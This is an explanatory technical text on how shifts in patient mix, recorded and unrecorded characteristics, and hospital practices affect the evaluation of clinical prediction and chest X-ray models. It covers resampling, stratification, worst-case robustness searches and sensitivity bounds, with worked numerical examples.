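Differences between hospitals can also come from their patients. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their model, a recurrent neural network that reads measurements in time order, predicted every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. It used 91 items, such as laboratory tests, transfusions and administrative data.

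The researchers split the records by age, sex, admission source and hospital type. For each split, they trained the model on 80% of the source data, then used MMD to compare its outputs for the remaining source patients and the target patients. Sex produced no significant shift, and the model performed about equally well for men and women. Among patients under 65, younger age groups showed larger shifts. Patients admitted from nursing homes or from other acute-care institutions also produced shifts.

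Models trained at the five academic hospitals transferred to the two community hospitals without a harmful shift, but models trained at community hospitals did not transfer well to academic ones. For patients aged 65 and over, AUROC fell by 0.05 and the area under the precision-recall curve by 0.02. For younger patients, AUROC rose by 0.07 while the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26.

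Subasri and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: community hospitals admit more patients from nursing homes, and some of the hospitals are urban while others are suburban. Their figures support the claim about nursing homes. The academic hospitals had 2.35 times as many admissions as the community hospitals, but only 1.33 times as many from nursing homes. Nursing-home patients' share of admissions was therefore about 1.8 times as large at the community hospitals (2.35/1.33). The share of patients aged 65 and over was only 1.1 times as large, so age alone would not account for most of this difference.

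Patient mix alone could lower a model's AUROC. Suppose that 20% of older patients from nursing homes die within two weeks, compared with 5% of other older patients, and that a model predicts death only from where each patient came from. By the formula used for Mount Sinai and the NIH, its AUROC would be 0.66 at a community hospital where 18% of older patients come from nursing homes and 0.61 at an academic hospital where 10% do. This difference of about 0.05 would arise even if both hospitals had identical care, equipment and records. Moving a model from the academic to the community hospital would raise its AUROC, which would fit the one-way result.

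There are other explanations. The academic models may have transferred better because they learned from more than twice as many admissions, at five hospitals instead of two. Record-keeping may also differ, since admissions with no recorded triage level, the urgency rating given on arrival, were about 3.5 times as common at the community hospitals. Comparing the two hospital types after matching them on admission source would show whether nursing-home patients account for the loss.

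A hospital's practices can also change while its label stays the same. At one of the seven hospitals, changes in how often staff ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, produced detectable shifts. AUROC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. But the researchers found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage. A sample enriched for a hospital therefore represents that hospital's practices during the years in the pool, and those practices may have changed since.

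### Three different tests

Researchers use three tests to find out how differences between hospitals affect a model's performance. Each test measures something different, and they can run only one of them by resampling.

| Test | Model | Patients used for testing | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the proportions of known hospitals | Fixed | Patients already in the pool | What happens if one of these hospitals supplies more of the patients? |
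| Leaving one hospital out | Retrained without that hospital | Patients of the excluded hospital | Does this way of building a model work at a hospital that supplied no training data? |
| Validating at a new hospital | Fixed | Patients from outside the development data | Does this particular model work there? |

Kore and colleagues enriched their sample for one of two Mississauga hospitals, which changed the proportions of hospitals already in their data. If a model is right for 90% of patients at one hospital and 84% at another, its accuracy on any mixture of the two must lie between those figures. No mixture can reproduce an accuracy of 70% at a third hospital whose patients are not in the pool. A researcher could weight the pool to match the third hospital's age and sex mix, but this would leave out its scanners, protocols and coding habits.

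Leaving a hospital out requires retraining, so it tests the method of building a model rather than the finished model, which developers may have trained on every hospital. Models trained with and without the hospital must also be scored on the same patients, and this condition can easily fail. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of models that predict antibiotic resistance, scored models on only a test subset of a hospital's patients if the hospital had supplied training data, and on all its patients if it had not. At one site, the median number of bacterial cultures was 3,729 in the first case and 18,869 in the second. The study cautions that this comparison does not match patients, and it also tested every training strategy on identical cultures.

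In one variant, Subasri and colleagues excluded one hospital from training and tested the model on others. Results for hospital 2 were best when they excluded hospital 3. Of all the hospitals, these two differed most in their share of patients from the diagnostic group on which the model performed worst, which consisted mainly of people receiving palliative care. *When More is Less* similarly found that adding a second hospital's X-rays could lower accuracy in the worst-served group of patients. For most single diseases, the loss was larger when the disease was rarer in the added data.

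Only validation at a new hospital measures how a finished model works there. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a Thai chest X-ray system on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals. Mean AUROC was 0.970, compared with 0.994 at the institution that developed the system. Sensitivity fell more, and the system detected only 67% of 118 cases of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. A pooled result like this can hide poor performance at one hospital.

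A new hospital also differs from the old one in several ways at once. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition in reading chest X-rays, compared results on a Spanish collection and an American one. The two differed in disease prevalence, types of case, X-ray direction, resolution and brightness, and the American test set was small. The organisers therefore call the comparison exploratory and warn against concluding that images from an outside hospital are inherently easier to read.

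## Recorded characteristics that change along with the chosen one

Enriching a sample for older patients also brings in more of whatever is common among them, and the mixture identity gives the amount. Let U be an accompanying variable, such as having an X-ray taken in bed, with share u_category inside the enriched category and u_rest among everyone else. Then

change in U's share = ε(1 − p)(u_category − u_rest).

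U's share rises by as much as the category's own share, ε(1 − p), only if everyone in the category has U and nobody outside it does. If U is equally common inside and outside the category, its share stays the same, and if U is rarer in the category, its share falls.

Suppose that 62% of patients are 65 or over, as in Mississauga, and that staff take 60% of older patients' X-rays and 30% of younger patients' X-rays at the bedside (both bedside figures are invented). Bedside images then make up 0.62 × 60% + 0.38 × 30% = 48.6% of the total. At ε = 50%, the older group's share rises by 19 points to 81%, which raises the bedside share by 0.19 × 30 = 5.7 points to 54.3%.

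Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of bedside images and 10% of other images, whatever the patient's age. Its overall error rate rises from 14.9% to 15.4%, although age has no effect on its errors. A table of results by age would be misleading in the same way, showing an error rate of 16% for older patients and 13% for younger ones.

Drift detectors have the same weakness. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained simple classifiers on the numbers that a large pre-trained network produces for each X-ray. The classifiers recognised the direction of the X-ray almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998, and the patient's race less well, at 0.88 to 0.89. An alert on an age-enriched sample could therefore be caused by extra front-to-back images, the usual kind at the bedside. Kore and colleagues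 stratified by five characteristics but not by the direction of the X-ray, so some of their alerts for older patients may have arisen this way.

### Disease changes too

The frequency of the disease a model is meant to detect often changes along with the chosen characteristic. Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Mitigation*, counted diagnoses in 112,105 chest X-rays from Stanford. An enlarged heart appeared in 15.4% of images of older patients and 10.3% of images of younger ones, divided at age 70. It appeared in 18.3% of images of Black patients, 12.9% of Asian patients and 11.5% of White patients. Fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion) was also more common in older patients, but less common in Black patients than in Asian or White patients.

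At ε = 50%, prevalence in the target sample is halfway between prevalence in the whole collection and prevalence in the enriched category. The table applies this to Mottez and colleagues' counts.

| Category enriched at ε = 50% | Base share | Enlarged heart | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (source sample) | – | 12.2% | 39.8% |
| Women | 42% | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| Older patients | 37% | 13.8% | 41.8% |
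| Black patients | 7% | 15.3% | 36.6% |

Enriching the sample for women hardly changes the prevalence of either disease. Enriching it for Black patients makes one disease more common and the other rarer. Positive predictive value would therefore tend to rise for the first disease and fall for the second, and averaging over findings could hide both changes.

Accompanying variables can also be related to each other. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that Black patients at Stanford were 56 years old on average and White patients 64. Enlarged hearts are more common at older ages, so the age difference cannot explain why they are more common among Black patients. It probably makes the gap look smaller than it would be at equal ages. In the Boston collection that Glocker and colleagues also used,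 women account for 60% of Black patients' images and 43% of White patients' images. Enriching that collection for women at ε = 50% would raise the share of images from Black patients from 18.7% to 21.3%.

### Keeping a log of the side effects

Kore and colleagues expected such changes and monitored the categories they were not enriching in each experiment. Their supplementary tables list the categories whose share rose more than 5% above its level in the full source data. They give an example from their simulations of changes in disease. A sample enriched for pneumonia also contains more images labelled "lung opacity", because pneumonia often shows up as an opacity in the lung. They call this unavoidable, given the limited size and diversity of their data.

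The tolerance determines which changes appear in the log. If 5% means five percentage points, the bedside share in the invented example would appear only above ε = 44%. If it means 5% of the original share, a change of 2.4 points is enough, and the bedside share would appear above ε = 21%. The difference matters most for rare characteristics. For example, a finding that doubled from 2% to 4% of images would not appear in the log under the five-point tolerance.

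To judge whether a side effect is large enough to matter, a reader needs both the log of shares and the model's error rate on each type of image, which the log does not contain. For example, if the share of bedside images rose by 5.7 percentage points and the model's error rate is 10 points higher on bedside images than on others, the side effect accounts for about 0.6 points of any change in the overall error rate.

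Logging each characteristic separately can also miss a change in how they combine. Suppose half of all inpatients are women, and all of these women but none of the men have bedside X-rays. Among outpatients, half are women and half have bedside X-rays, but the two are unrelated, so a quarter are women with bedside X-rays. Enriching for inpatients leaves the shares of women and of bedside X-rays at 50%, so no change is logged. Yet women with bedside X-rays become more common, and if the model does badly on their images, its error rate rises.

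A summary of each characteristic can account for falls as well as rises in the groups' shares. *DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) compares two datasets one characteristic at a time with the Renkonen index, an ecology measure that adds up each group's smaller share across the two datasets. The index is 1 when the shares are identical and 0 when the datasets have no groups in common. In the bedside example, it is 0.81 for age and 0.943 for type of X-ray. *DSAP* tests the method on collections of face photographs, but the index works for any recorded category. It measures how much a characteristic changed, but the effect on the model also depends on the error rates.

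### Holding a recorded variable fixed

A researcher can keep another recorded characteristic from changing by drawing from joint strata, which are combinations of characteristics such as "65 or over, bedside". To raise the older group's share to 81% while keeping bedside images at 48.6%, she sets the bedside share to 48.6% within each age group and draws images from each of the four combinations in those proportions.

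| Share of sample | Source | Plain enrichment | Joint strata |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and over, bedside | 37.2% | 48.6% | 39.4% |
| 65 and over, other | 24.8% | 32.4% | 41.6% |
| Under 65, bedside | 11.4% | 5.7% | 9.2% |
| Under 65, other | 26.6% | 13.3% | 9.8% |
| All bedside images | 48.6% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| Model's error rate | 14.9% | 15.4% | 14.9% |

The error rate no longer changes, which is correct for a model that age doesn't affect.

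If age does affect the error rate, sampling from joint strata preserves that effect. Suppose the model's error rate is 4 points higher for older patients on both types of image. Plain enrichment then raises the overall error rate by 1.33 points, while sampling from joint strata raises it by 0.19 × 4 = 0.76 points. The other 0.57 points under plain enrichment come from the additional bedside images.

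A researcher can also obtain this split without drawing a new sample. Let u_O,v and u_Y,v be the shares of image type v among older and younger patients, and e_O,v and e_Y,v the model's error rates on that type in the two groups. Then

change in error = ε(1 − p) × [Σ_v ½(u_O,v + u_Y,v)(e_O,v − e_Y,v) + Σ_v ½(e_O,v + e_Y,v)(u_O,v − u_Y,v)].

The first sum compares the ages on the same mix of images, and the second gives the effect of their different mixes. With the numbers above, the sums are 4 and 3 points, and multiplying each by 0.19 gives 0.76 and 0.57.

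When the gap between age groups is larger on bedside images than on others, the result depends on which mix of images the researcher holds fixed. The source sample must then also have the same share of bedside images in both age groups. Otherwise the comparison includes the effect of removing some bedside images of older patients and adding more of younger patients.

Weighting the joint strata serves the same purpose, as does matching each older patient with a younger one who shares the other recorded characteristics, such as sex, patient class and type of X-ray.

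However, a balanced variable may not explain a gap between groups. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out when it does in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. If patients with the same measurements have the same risk of disease in every group, and the groups differ only in how common those measurements are, balancing the measurements removes the gap for a model that uses only the measurements and not the group. If the groups instead differ only in how common the disease is, and sick patients have the same mix of measurements in every group, as do healthy patients, balancing the diagnosis removes the gap for such a model. If neither condition holds, a gap can remain even for the best possible predictor. Researchers therefore have to state how they think the groups differ before choosing what to balance.

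### Correcting test sets for race, age and disease

Glocker and colleagues applied this kind of correction to a dispute about race. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported that chest X-ray models were more likely to wrongly classify sick patients as healthy in some groups, including Black, female and young patients. Glocker and colleagues suspected that the make-up of the test sets might explain part of this. They trained one network on the Stanford collection and one on the Boston collection, and set each threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. They then drew new test sets with replacement so that the races were equal in number and balanced in age and disease prevalence.

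For the label "no finding", a false positive is a patient wrongly given the all-clear.

| False positive rate | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, Boston, original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| No finding, Boston, resampled | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| No finding, Stanford, original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| No finding, Stanford, resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, Boston, original | 22% | 20% | 15% |
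| Pleural effusion, Boston, resampled | 22% | 22% | 16% |

After resampling, the gap for "no finding" disappeared at Stanford and shrank from eight points to two in Boston. The gap for pleural effusion remained, and the Stanford network still detected only 72% of effusions in Black patients, compared with 78% in White and 80% in Asian patients. Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models really are worse at finding effusions in Black patients, although in Boston the AUROC for Black patients was as high as for the other groups.

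Correcting for prevalence probably did little by itself to shrink the gap for "no finding". A false positive rate counts only patients without the label, so drawing more or fewer patients with it leaves the rate unchanged. The gap more likely shrank because the age correction changed which patients were in each group, or because balancing the diseases changed what was wrong with the sick patients. A model can more easily mistake a subtle abnormality than a large effusion for a clear X-ray.

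A result in *meval* (2025) also fits this reading. Sutariya and Petersen built a Boston test set by drawing 35 images for each of 11 labels in each of the five largest race groups. This balanced the number of positive images across races but did not balance age. Specificity for "no finding" still differed significantly between races, while AUROC did not. The test set had only 1,757 images and the model differed from the one Glocker and colleagues used, so the comparison with their results is suggestive at best.

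Glocker and colleagues tested each network on the other hospital's images to find out whether the training data caused the gaps. The gaps stayed much the same. In Boston, the false positive rate for "no finding" among Black patients was 25% with either network. The researchers see this as a sign that the make-up of the test sets is responsible. But "no finding" was more common among Black patients than White patients in both training collections, so the two networks could have learned the same bias.

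Drawing with replacement also made the corrected results look too certain. For the 562 Asian patients in the Boston test set, the 95% interval for AUROC on "no finding" narrowed from 0.84–0.88 to 0.84–0.85 after resampling, although resampling had only added copies of existing patients.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* later calculated the gap between race groups within each joint stratum for its 117 models, then averaged the gaps across strata.

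| Held fixed | Models with a significant race gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Hospital | 114 of 117 |
| Hospital and direction of X-ray | 102 of 117 |
| Hospital and age band | 103 of 117 |
| All three | 88 of 117 |

X-ray direction and patient age therefore don't account for most of these gaps. This does not contradict the result from Glocker and colleagues, because the later study's 13 findings did not include "no finding", the label whose gap had mostly disappeared. The fall from 114 to 88 is harder to interpret. Some gaps may have been due to age or X-ray direction, but a test with smaller groups also misses more real gaps.

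Insurance, which varies with age, is a clearer example. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of images from people insured by Medicare, the US public programme mainly for older people, but only 28% from those insured by Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Within hospitals, 59 of the 117 models had significantly different AUROCs for different insurance groups, but none did when the researchers compared only patients in the same age band. Age may well explain those differences, though a typical model would have needed an AUROC gap of 0.107 to reach significance in the same-age comparison.

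In 2026, Gupta and colleagues used a Boston test set rebalanced to equalize group sizes while preserving disease prevalence. They write that this lets researchers attribute differences in AUROC to the model instead of to prevalence. Differences in age, severity of illness or X-ray type could still contribute, unless the resampling balances those too.

### When the accompanying variable should change

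Holding a variable fixed is wrong if the researcher wants to forecast what will happen at a hospital. As a hospital's patients age, more of them will be too frail to stand for an X-ray, and bedside imaging will increase. In the invented example, the forecast should therefore be the 15.4% error rate from plain enrichment. The 14.9% from joint strata would be right only if the share of X-rays taken at the bedside stayed the same as the patients aged.

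The researcher needs the 14.9% figure to find out whether age itself affects the model. Together, the two figures show that the hospital should expect more errors and could reduce them by improving the model on bedside images. Collecting more training images of older people who can stand would not help.

The same rule applies to disease prevalence. It should rise with age in a forecast of positive predictive value for an ageing town, but stay fixed in a comparison of how well the model reads chest images from older and younger patients. Kurian and colleagues let prevalence rise with age in their shifted test sets because the two usually change together. Their proposed method's AUROC for detecting enlarged hearts in the Boston collection fell from 0.790 without a shift to 0.760 at the strongest shift. The training patients and the prevalence also changed, so that fall does not measure the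 effect of age alone.

They also argue that a network forced during training to ignore age may lose something useful, because age carries diagnostic information. They tried a standard method that penalises a network when a second network can predict the patient's age from the first one's internal numbers. Without a shift, this reduced the network's dependence on age by about a third compared with ordinary training, but the benefit disappeared at the strongest shift.

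The choice of what to hold fixed in a forecast depends on why the two characteristics go together. If older patients have more bedside X-rays because they are frail, the link will probably hold in the new population, but it may not hold elsewhere if the reason is that the geriatric ward owns a portable machine. A forecast can also mix the two approaches, for example by letting bedside imaging rise with age while holding each hospital's share of patients fixed, so that the mix of scanners and coding habits doesn't change at the same time.

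### Too few patients, or patients who don't exist

Adding the direction of the X-ray to Kore and colleagues' five characteristics would halve the average number of images per combination, to at most about 42 in a sample of 4,000. Sutariya and Petersen filled only one combination of race and label at a time, but some combinations still had fewer than 35 images, so they used every image available for those.

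*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* shows that fixing more characteristics can make differences between groups harder to detect. Its test could use a resample only if every group in every stratum had images with and without the finding. With hospital, X-ray direction and age band all fixed, a median of only 258 of 1,000 resamples met that condition. The AUROC gap between races that a typical model needed for significance rose from 0.066 with only the hospital fixed to 0.143 with all three fixed, so a model could rank one group's images considerably worse than another's without the test detecting it.

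If no patients have a given combination of characteristics, weighting cannot add them. The researcher can merge categories, such as using two age bands instead of four, but patients within a wide band still differ in age. She can leave the combination out, but then the result applies only to the remaining kinds of patients. Or she can choose weights that fix the overall share of each characteristic but not the share of every combination. This needs fewer patients per stratum, but the shares of the combinations can then change unnoticed, as in the log.

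Some combinations are empty because they make no medical sense. For example, a sample enriched for outpatients that kept the hospital's share of intensive-care patients would need outpatients in intensive care. Other combinations exist but are unusual. In the joint-strata sample above, 48.6% of the younger patients' X-rays were taken at the bedside, compared with 30% in the hospital, so these patients are probably sicker than usual. Among the older patients, the share of X-rays not taken at the bedside rises from 40% to 51%, and people who can stand for an X-ray at 80 are probably fitter than most people their age. The sample has the right number of older patients, but it compares unusually healthy older people with unusually sick younger ones.

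## Unmeasured characteristics and what they do to the conclusion

Researchers can log or hold fixed only characteristics that someone has recorded. Kore and colleagues could not examine race or ethnicity because the Mississauga hospitals don't collect that information. Koch and colleagues write that the characteristics that define important groups of patients are often unmeasured or unidentified.

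In their survey, Dombrowski and colleagues argue that when researchers running such simulations control only a fraction of the possible covariates, a detected shift may come from a changed mix of unobserved ones instead of from the characteristic they meant to change. They direct this objection at Koch and colleagues' retinal study. They also say that unmeasured confounders could have affected the strength of the shifts in Mississauga.

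The mixture identity also holds for unrecorded characteristics, so an unmeasured confounder enters the target sample just as a recorded one does, but it does not appear in any log. It can also hide an effect. Suppose a model's error rate is 4 percentage points higher for older patients than for younger ones X-rayed on the same machine, and 10 points lower on a new machine than on an old one. If 60% of older patients and 20% of younger ones are X-rayed on the new machine, the two effects cancel, since (0.6 − 0.2) × 10 = 4, and enriching for older patients leaves the error rate unchanged.

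The objection concerns the cause of an alert, not whether the samples differ. Koch and colleagues selected their all-female sample by sex and balanced nothing else. When the classifier test recognised this sample, the network may have responded to a sign of sex in the retina, or the women may have differed from the men in age or in the clinic they attended. Kore and colleagues write that no trustworthy automated method yet exists for finding the cause of a drift.

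### A wrong cause and a wrong forecast

An unmeasured characteristic can lead a researcher to attribute its effect to age or sex. It can also make a forecast wrong, because the older or female patients at a new hospital may differ in that characteristic from those in the pool.

Either mistake can occur without the other. In the bedside example, blaming age is wrong because age has no effect on the model's errors, but the forecast of a 15.4% error rate is right for any hospital that has the simulated age mix and takes bedside X-rays of each age group as often as the original hospital does. Conversely, a researcher may correctly blame age for a model's errors but forecast the error rate badly because the new hospital's older patients are frailer.

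Balancing other recorded characteristics can help to find the cause, but only information about the new hospital can improve the forecast.

### What within-category stability requires

Let G be a patient's recorded category and R everything else about the patient, including the image, the diagnosis and all unrecorded characteristics. Within-category stability means that

P_new(R | G = g) = P_pool(R | G = g) for every category g.

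A forecast of the error rate needs less than this. It is enough that the model's error rate in each category, e_g, stays the same. If the new hospital's rates are e′_g and its categories have shares q_g, the forecast misses the true error rate by

Σ q_g (e′_g − e_g).

*Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) uses a related assumption called conditional transportability. Given a patient's measured characteristics, the outcome is independent of whether the patient belongs to the original or the new population, so patients with the same measured characteristics have the same risk in both. The method also requires that every kind of patient in the new population could have appeared in the original one.

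X must include everything the model uses, which for an X-ray model means the image. Steingrimsson and colleagues therefore need images from the new hospital, but they allow those images to differ from the old ones. Within-category stability is a stronger assumption because it also requires the images in each category to have the same distribution at both hospitals.

A hospital can check the part about images by running a drift detector on X-rays from its own older patients and the pool's older patients, then doing the same for younger patients. An alert would mean that the images within a category have changed. Even without an alert, patients with similar images may have different diagnoses. Steingrimsson and colleagues call their assumption untestable without outcomes from the new population.

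### A hospital with more bedside X-rays

Suppose nobody recorded which X-rays staff took at the bedside. A new hospital has the same age mix as the simulation, but it takes bedside X-rays of 80% of its older patients and 60% of its younger ones. As before, the model is wrong on 20% of bedside images and 10% of others.

| | Simulated sample | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 65 and over | 81% | 81% |
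| Bedside share, 65 and over | 60% | 80% |
| Bedside share, under 65 | 30% | 60% |
| Error rate, 65 and over | 16% | 18% |
| Error rate, under 65 | 13% | 16% |
| Overall error rate | 15.4% | 17.6% |

The forecast is 2.2 points too low: 0.81 × 2 points from the older patients plus 0.19 × 3 points from the younger ones.

Drawing more samples does not reduce this gap, and neither would a larger pool from the same hospital. With one sample of 4,000 images, the 95% interval around the simulated error rate runs from about 14.3% to 16.5%. It narrows to 15.1% to 15.8% with ten independent samples, and to 15.3% to 15.5% with a hundred. The true error rate of 17.6% lies outside all three intervals, so the extra samples only make the wrong forecast look more certain.

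New information would help, and some kinds take much less work to collect than others. The new hospital would need confirmed diagnoses for somewhat more than 2,000 images to have an 80% chance of directly detecting the difference between 15.4% and 17.6%. But noting how staff had taken 100 X-rays of its older patients would be enough to tell 60% from 80%. The researcher would also have to sort the pool's images by type to learn the two error rates. Software could probably do much of this, since Gupta and colleagues' classifiers recognised the direction of an X-ray almost perfectly.

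### Hiding a variable on purpose

*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) shows how much damage a hidden characteristic can do when its link with the outcome changes. The researchers used the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States. They trained networks on data from three regions to predict from the first 48 hours of a hospital stay whether the patient would die in hospital, then tested them on a fourth region, the South.

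To create a confounder, Zhang and colleagues discarded patients until men died more often than women in the training data and less often in the test data. In the training regions, they aimed for death rates of 60% to 80% among men and 5% to 15% among women. In the South, which they used for testing, they aimed for 10% among men and 50% among women.

The procedure treats each sex in each region separately. Let τ be the current death rate and μ the target. If τ is too high, each patient who died is dropped with probability

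1 − [(1 − τ)/τ] × [μ/(1 − μ)].

If τ is too low, each survivor is dropped with probability

1 − [τ/(1 − τ)] × [(1 − μ)/μ].

In the South, 11.7% of all patients died. If the rate was the same for both sexes, the procedure had to drop 87% of the women who survived and 16% of the men who died, which would leave about 23% of all women and 98% of all men. If there were equal numbers of women and men to begin with, men would make up about 81% of the remaining sample, close to the 82.8% that Zhang and colleagues report.

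The procedure was meant to change the link between sex and death, but it also changed the proportion of men, which ranged from 35.7% in the Midwest to 82.8% in the South. Drawing equal numbers of men and women afterwards would correct this but discard more patients. One of the published figures for the Midwest is probably wrong, because raising men's death rate there from about 9% to the stated target of 80% should have removed nearly nine in ten men and few women, leaving a sample with far less than 36% men.

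The table gives AUROC at the test site for networks trained elsewhere, with and without the patient's sex as an input. The last column is for a network trained at the test site without sex as an input. The second row repeats the experiment on chest X-rays, with pneumonia as the outcome and a Spanish collection as the test site.

| Outcome | Sex hidden from the network | Sex supplied | Trained at the test site |
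|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.766 | 0.652 | 0.886 |
| Pneumonia | 0.640 | 0.669 | 0.840 |

Before the researchers discarded any patients, a network trained on data from the other regions reached 0.879 in the South, so the region itself was not the problem. The score of 0.886 is inflated because a network trained on the South's altered records could use the South's own link between sex and death.

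Hiding sex from the intensive-care network reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. The network could still partly infer sex from other inputs, such as weight. For pneumonia, the difference between 0.640 and 0.669 is smaller than the variation between repeated runs. A network can probably recognise sex from a chest X-ray, so withholding the recorded value may change little.

Zhang and colleagues also tried seven training methods designed to ignore links that hold only in some places. With sex hidden, these methods scored between 0.750 and 0.782 on the intensive-care data, about the same as ordinary training. The shift was far more extreme than any real hospital is likely to produce, so the results do not predict how much performance would drop at one. But they show why resampling cannot reveal such a problem. Increasing the share of women in the training regions' records would have added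 women who mostly survived, whereas half of the women in the South's sample died.

### Searching for the worst case

Instead of forecasting one new population, a researcher can ask how badly the model could do in any population that differs from the pool by a limited amount. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, do this by searching the existing data for the patients on whom the model performs worst. The user chooses characteristics whose distribution must stay fixed (Z), others that may change (W), and the fraction of patients to keep (1 − α). If h(W, Z) is the chance of keeping a patient, the worst-case error is the largest possible value of

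E[h(W, Z) × error rate given W and Z] / (1 − α),

where the average of h must equal 1 − α for every value of Z, so that the distribution of Z does not change.

In the bedside example, suppose someone has recorded the type of X-ray. The researcher starts from the simulated sample, fixes age, lets the type vary and keeps the worst half of each age group, which is the half with as many bedside images as possible. Bedside images then make up all of the images kept from older patients and 60% of those kept from younger ones. The error rate is 20% for older patients and 16% for younger ones, or 19.2% overall. This is higher than the new hospital's 17.6%, and it is an upper limit for any hospital with this age mix where neither type of X-ray is more than twice as common within an age group as it is in the pool.

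If nobody has recorded the type of X-ray, the search can use only age. The worst sample it can then find contains only older patients and has an error rate of 16%, which is lower than the new hospital's actual rate.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. Doctors ordered one laboratory test for 11% of patients at the hospital that supplied the data and for 23% at a second hospital with similar patients. The researchers held patients' demographics and disease status fixed and let test ordering vary. When they kept only the 39% of patients on whom the model performed worst, the test-ordering rate reached 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on those patients roughly matched its actual accuracy at the second hospital.

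This is encouraging, but it is a single comparison between hospitals chosen because they differed mainly in the variable under study. The researchers also point out that the method cannot assess situations absent from the data, such as events that occur in intensive care but never in an emergency department. The result describes the effect of a change in practice only if the fixed variables include enough of the confounders.

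Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) object in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* that the worst case may also be implausible. In their example, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. If the user keeps less than 27% of the patients, the worst group consists only of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. No hospital would test its healthy patients and leave its sick ones untested. The worst half in the bedside example has a milder version of the same fault, because every older patient in it has a bedside X-ray.

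Thams and colleagues instead let the user specify how a characteristic may change. For a yes-or-no characteristic, they add a number δ to the logarithm of its odds and limit the size of δ. Tripling the odds of a bedside X-ray (δ = ln 3, about 1.1) would raise the share of bedside X-rays from 60% to 82% among older patients and from 30% to 56% among younger ones. The model's error rate would then be 17.7%, close to the new hospital's 17.6%.

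Searching through many such changes by reweighting the data can give noisy results. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the error rate after the change as

E[error] + δ·A + ½δ²·B,

where A and B can be estimated from the original data. If δ is the same for everyone, A is the average covariance between the model's errors and the characteristic within each category. Here A is 0.0234 and B is −0.0023, so the approximation gives 17.9% instead of the exact 17.7%. It is less reliable for large changes.

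The method still requires a record of the type of X-ray, and someone must judge whether tripling the odds is realistic. Thams and colleagues warn that the result will be too optimistic if the user leaves out an important change. They add that their method does not readily extend to changes in the images of people with the same recorded attributes. It therefore also assumes some stability within each category, although a longer list of attributes makes that assumption more plausible.

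### Bounding the effect of an omitted variable

When nobody has recorded the characteristic at all, a researcher can still ask how strong its effect would have to be to change the conclusion. Epidemiologists do this with a bound by Ding and VanderWeele, which *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) sets out. It needs two ratios. One, r₁, is the largest factor by which any value of the unrecorded characteristic is more common in one group than in the other. The other, r₂, is the largest factor by which the characteristic can raise the risk of the outcome, which here is an error by the model. The characteristic alone can then raise the ratio of the two groups' error rates to at most

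B = r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂ − 1).

Among older patients in the bedside example, bedside X-rays are 80/60 = 1.33 times as common at the new hospital as in the pool, and they double the error rate. The bound is 1.33 × 2/(1.33 + 2 − 1) = 1.14, so the older patients' error rate could rise from 16% to at most 18.3%. It rises to 18%. For younger patients, both ratios are 2, so the bound is 1.33 and their error rate could rise from 13% to at most 17.3%. Combining the two age groups gives an upper limit of 18.1% for the new hospital, whose true rate is 17.6%.

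This limit assumes that no other unrecorded difference between the hospitals affects the model's errors. The researcher also has to guess both ratios, perhaps from published figures for other hospitals.

She can instead work backwards from an error rate the hospital would not accept. *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Meta-Analyses* (2017) states that if the two ratios are equal, each must be at least B + √(B² − B) to produce a factor of B. If the limit for older patients is 20%, B is 20/16 = 1.25, and each ratio must be at least 1.81. The hospital can then ask whether any characteristic is likely to be 1.8 times as common among its older patients and also to multiply the error rate by 1.8.

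The same bound helps to judge whether age causes the difference in error rates between older and younger patients. In the pool, the older patients' error rate is 16/13 = 1.23 times the younger patients' rate. Bedside X-rays are twice as common among older patients and double the error rate, so they could account for a factor of up to 1.33. The pool's results by age are therefore no evidence that age itself affects the model.

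*Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) proposes an alternative that needs one fewer parameter and can give tighter bounds. It applies only to binary outcomes, such as whether a prediction is right or wrong.

Researchers can use Steingrimsson and colleagues' sensitivity analysis without specifying which characteristic is unmeasured. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the analysis multiplies every patient's odds of disease by the same factor, e^η. Suppose the model does not flag a patient whose measured characteristics imply a 20% risk of disease. If e^η is 2, the risk becomes 0.4/1.2 = 33%, which is also the chance that the model has missed a case. Averaging these chances of error over the new hospital's patients gives an error rate for each value of η. Steingrimsson and colleagues suggest choosing the range of η from plausible values for the prevalence of disease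 in the new population.

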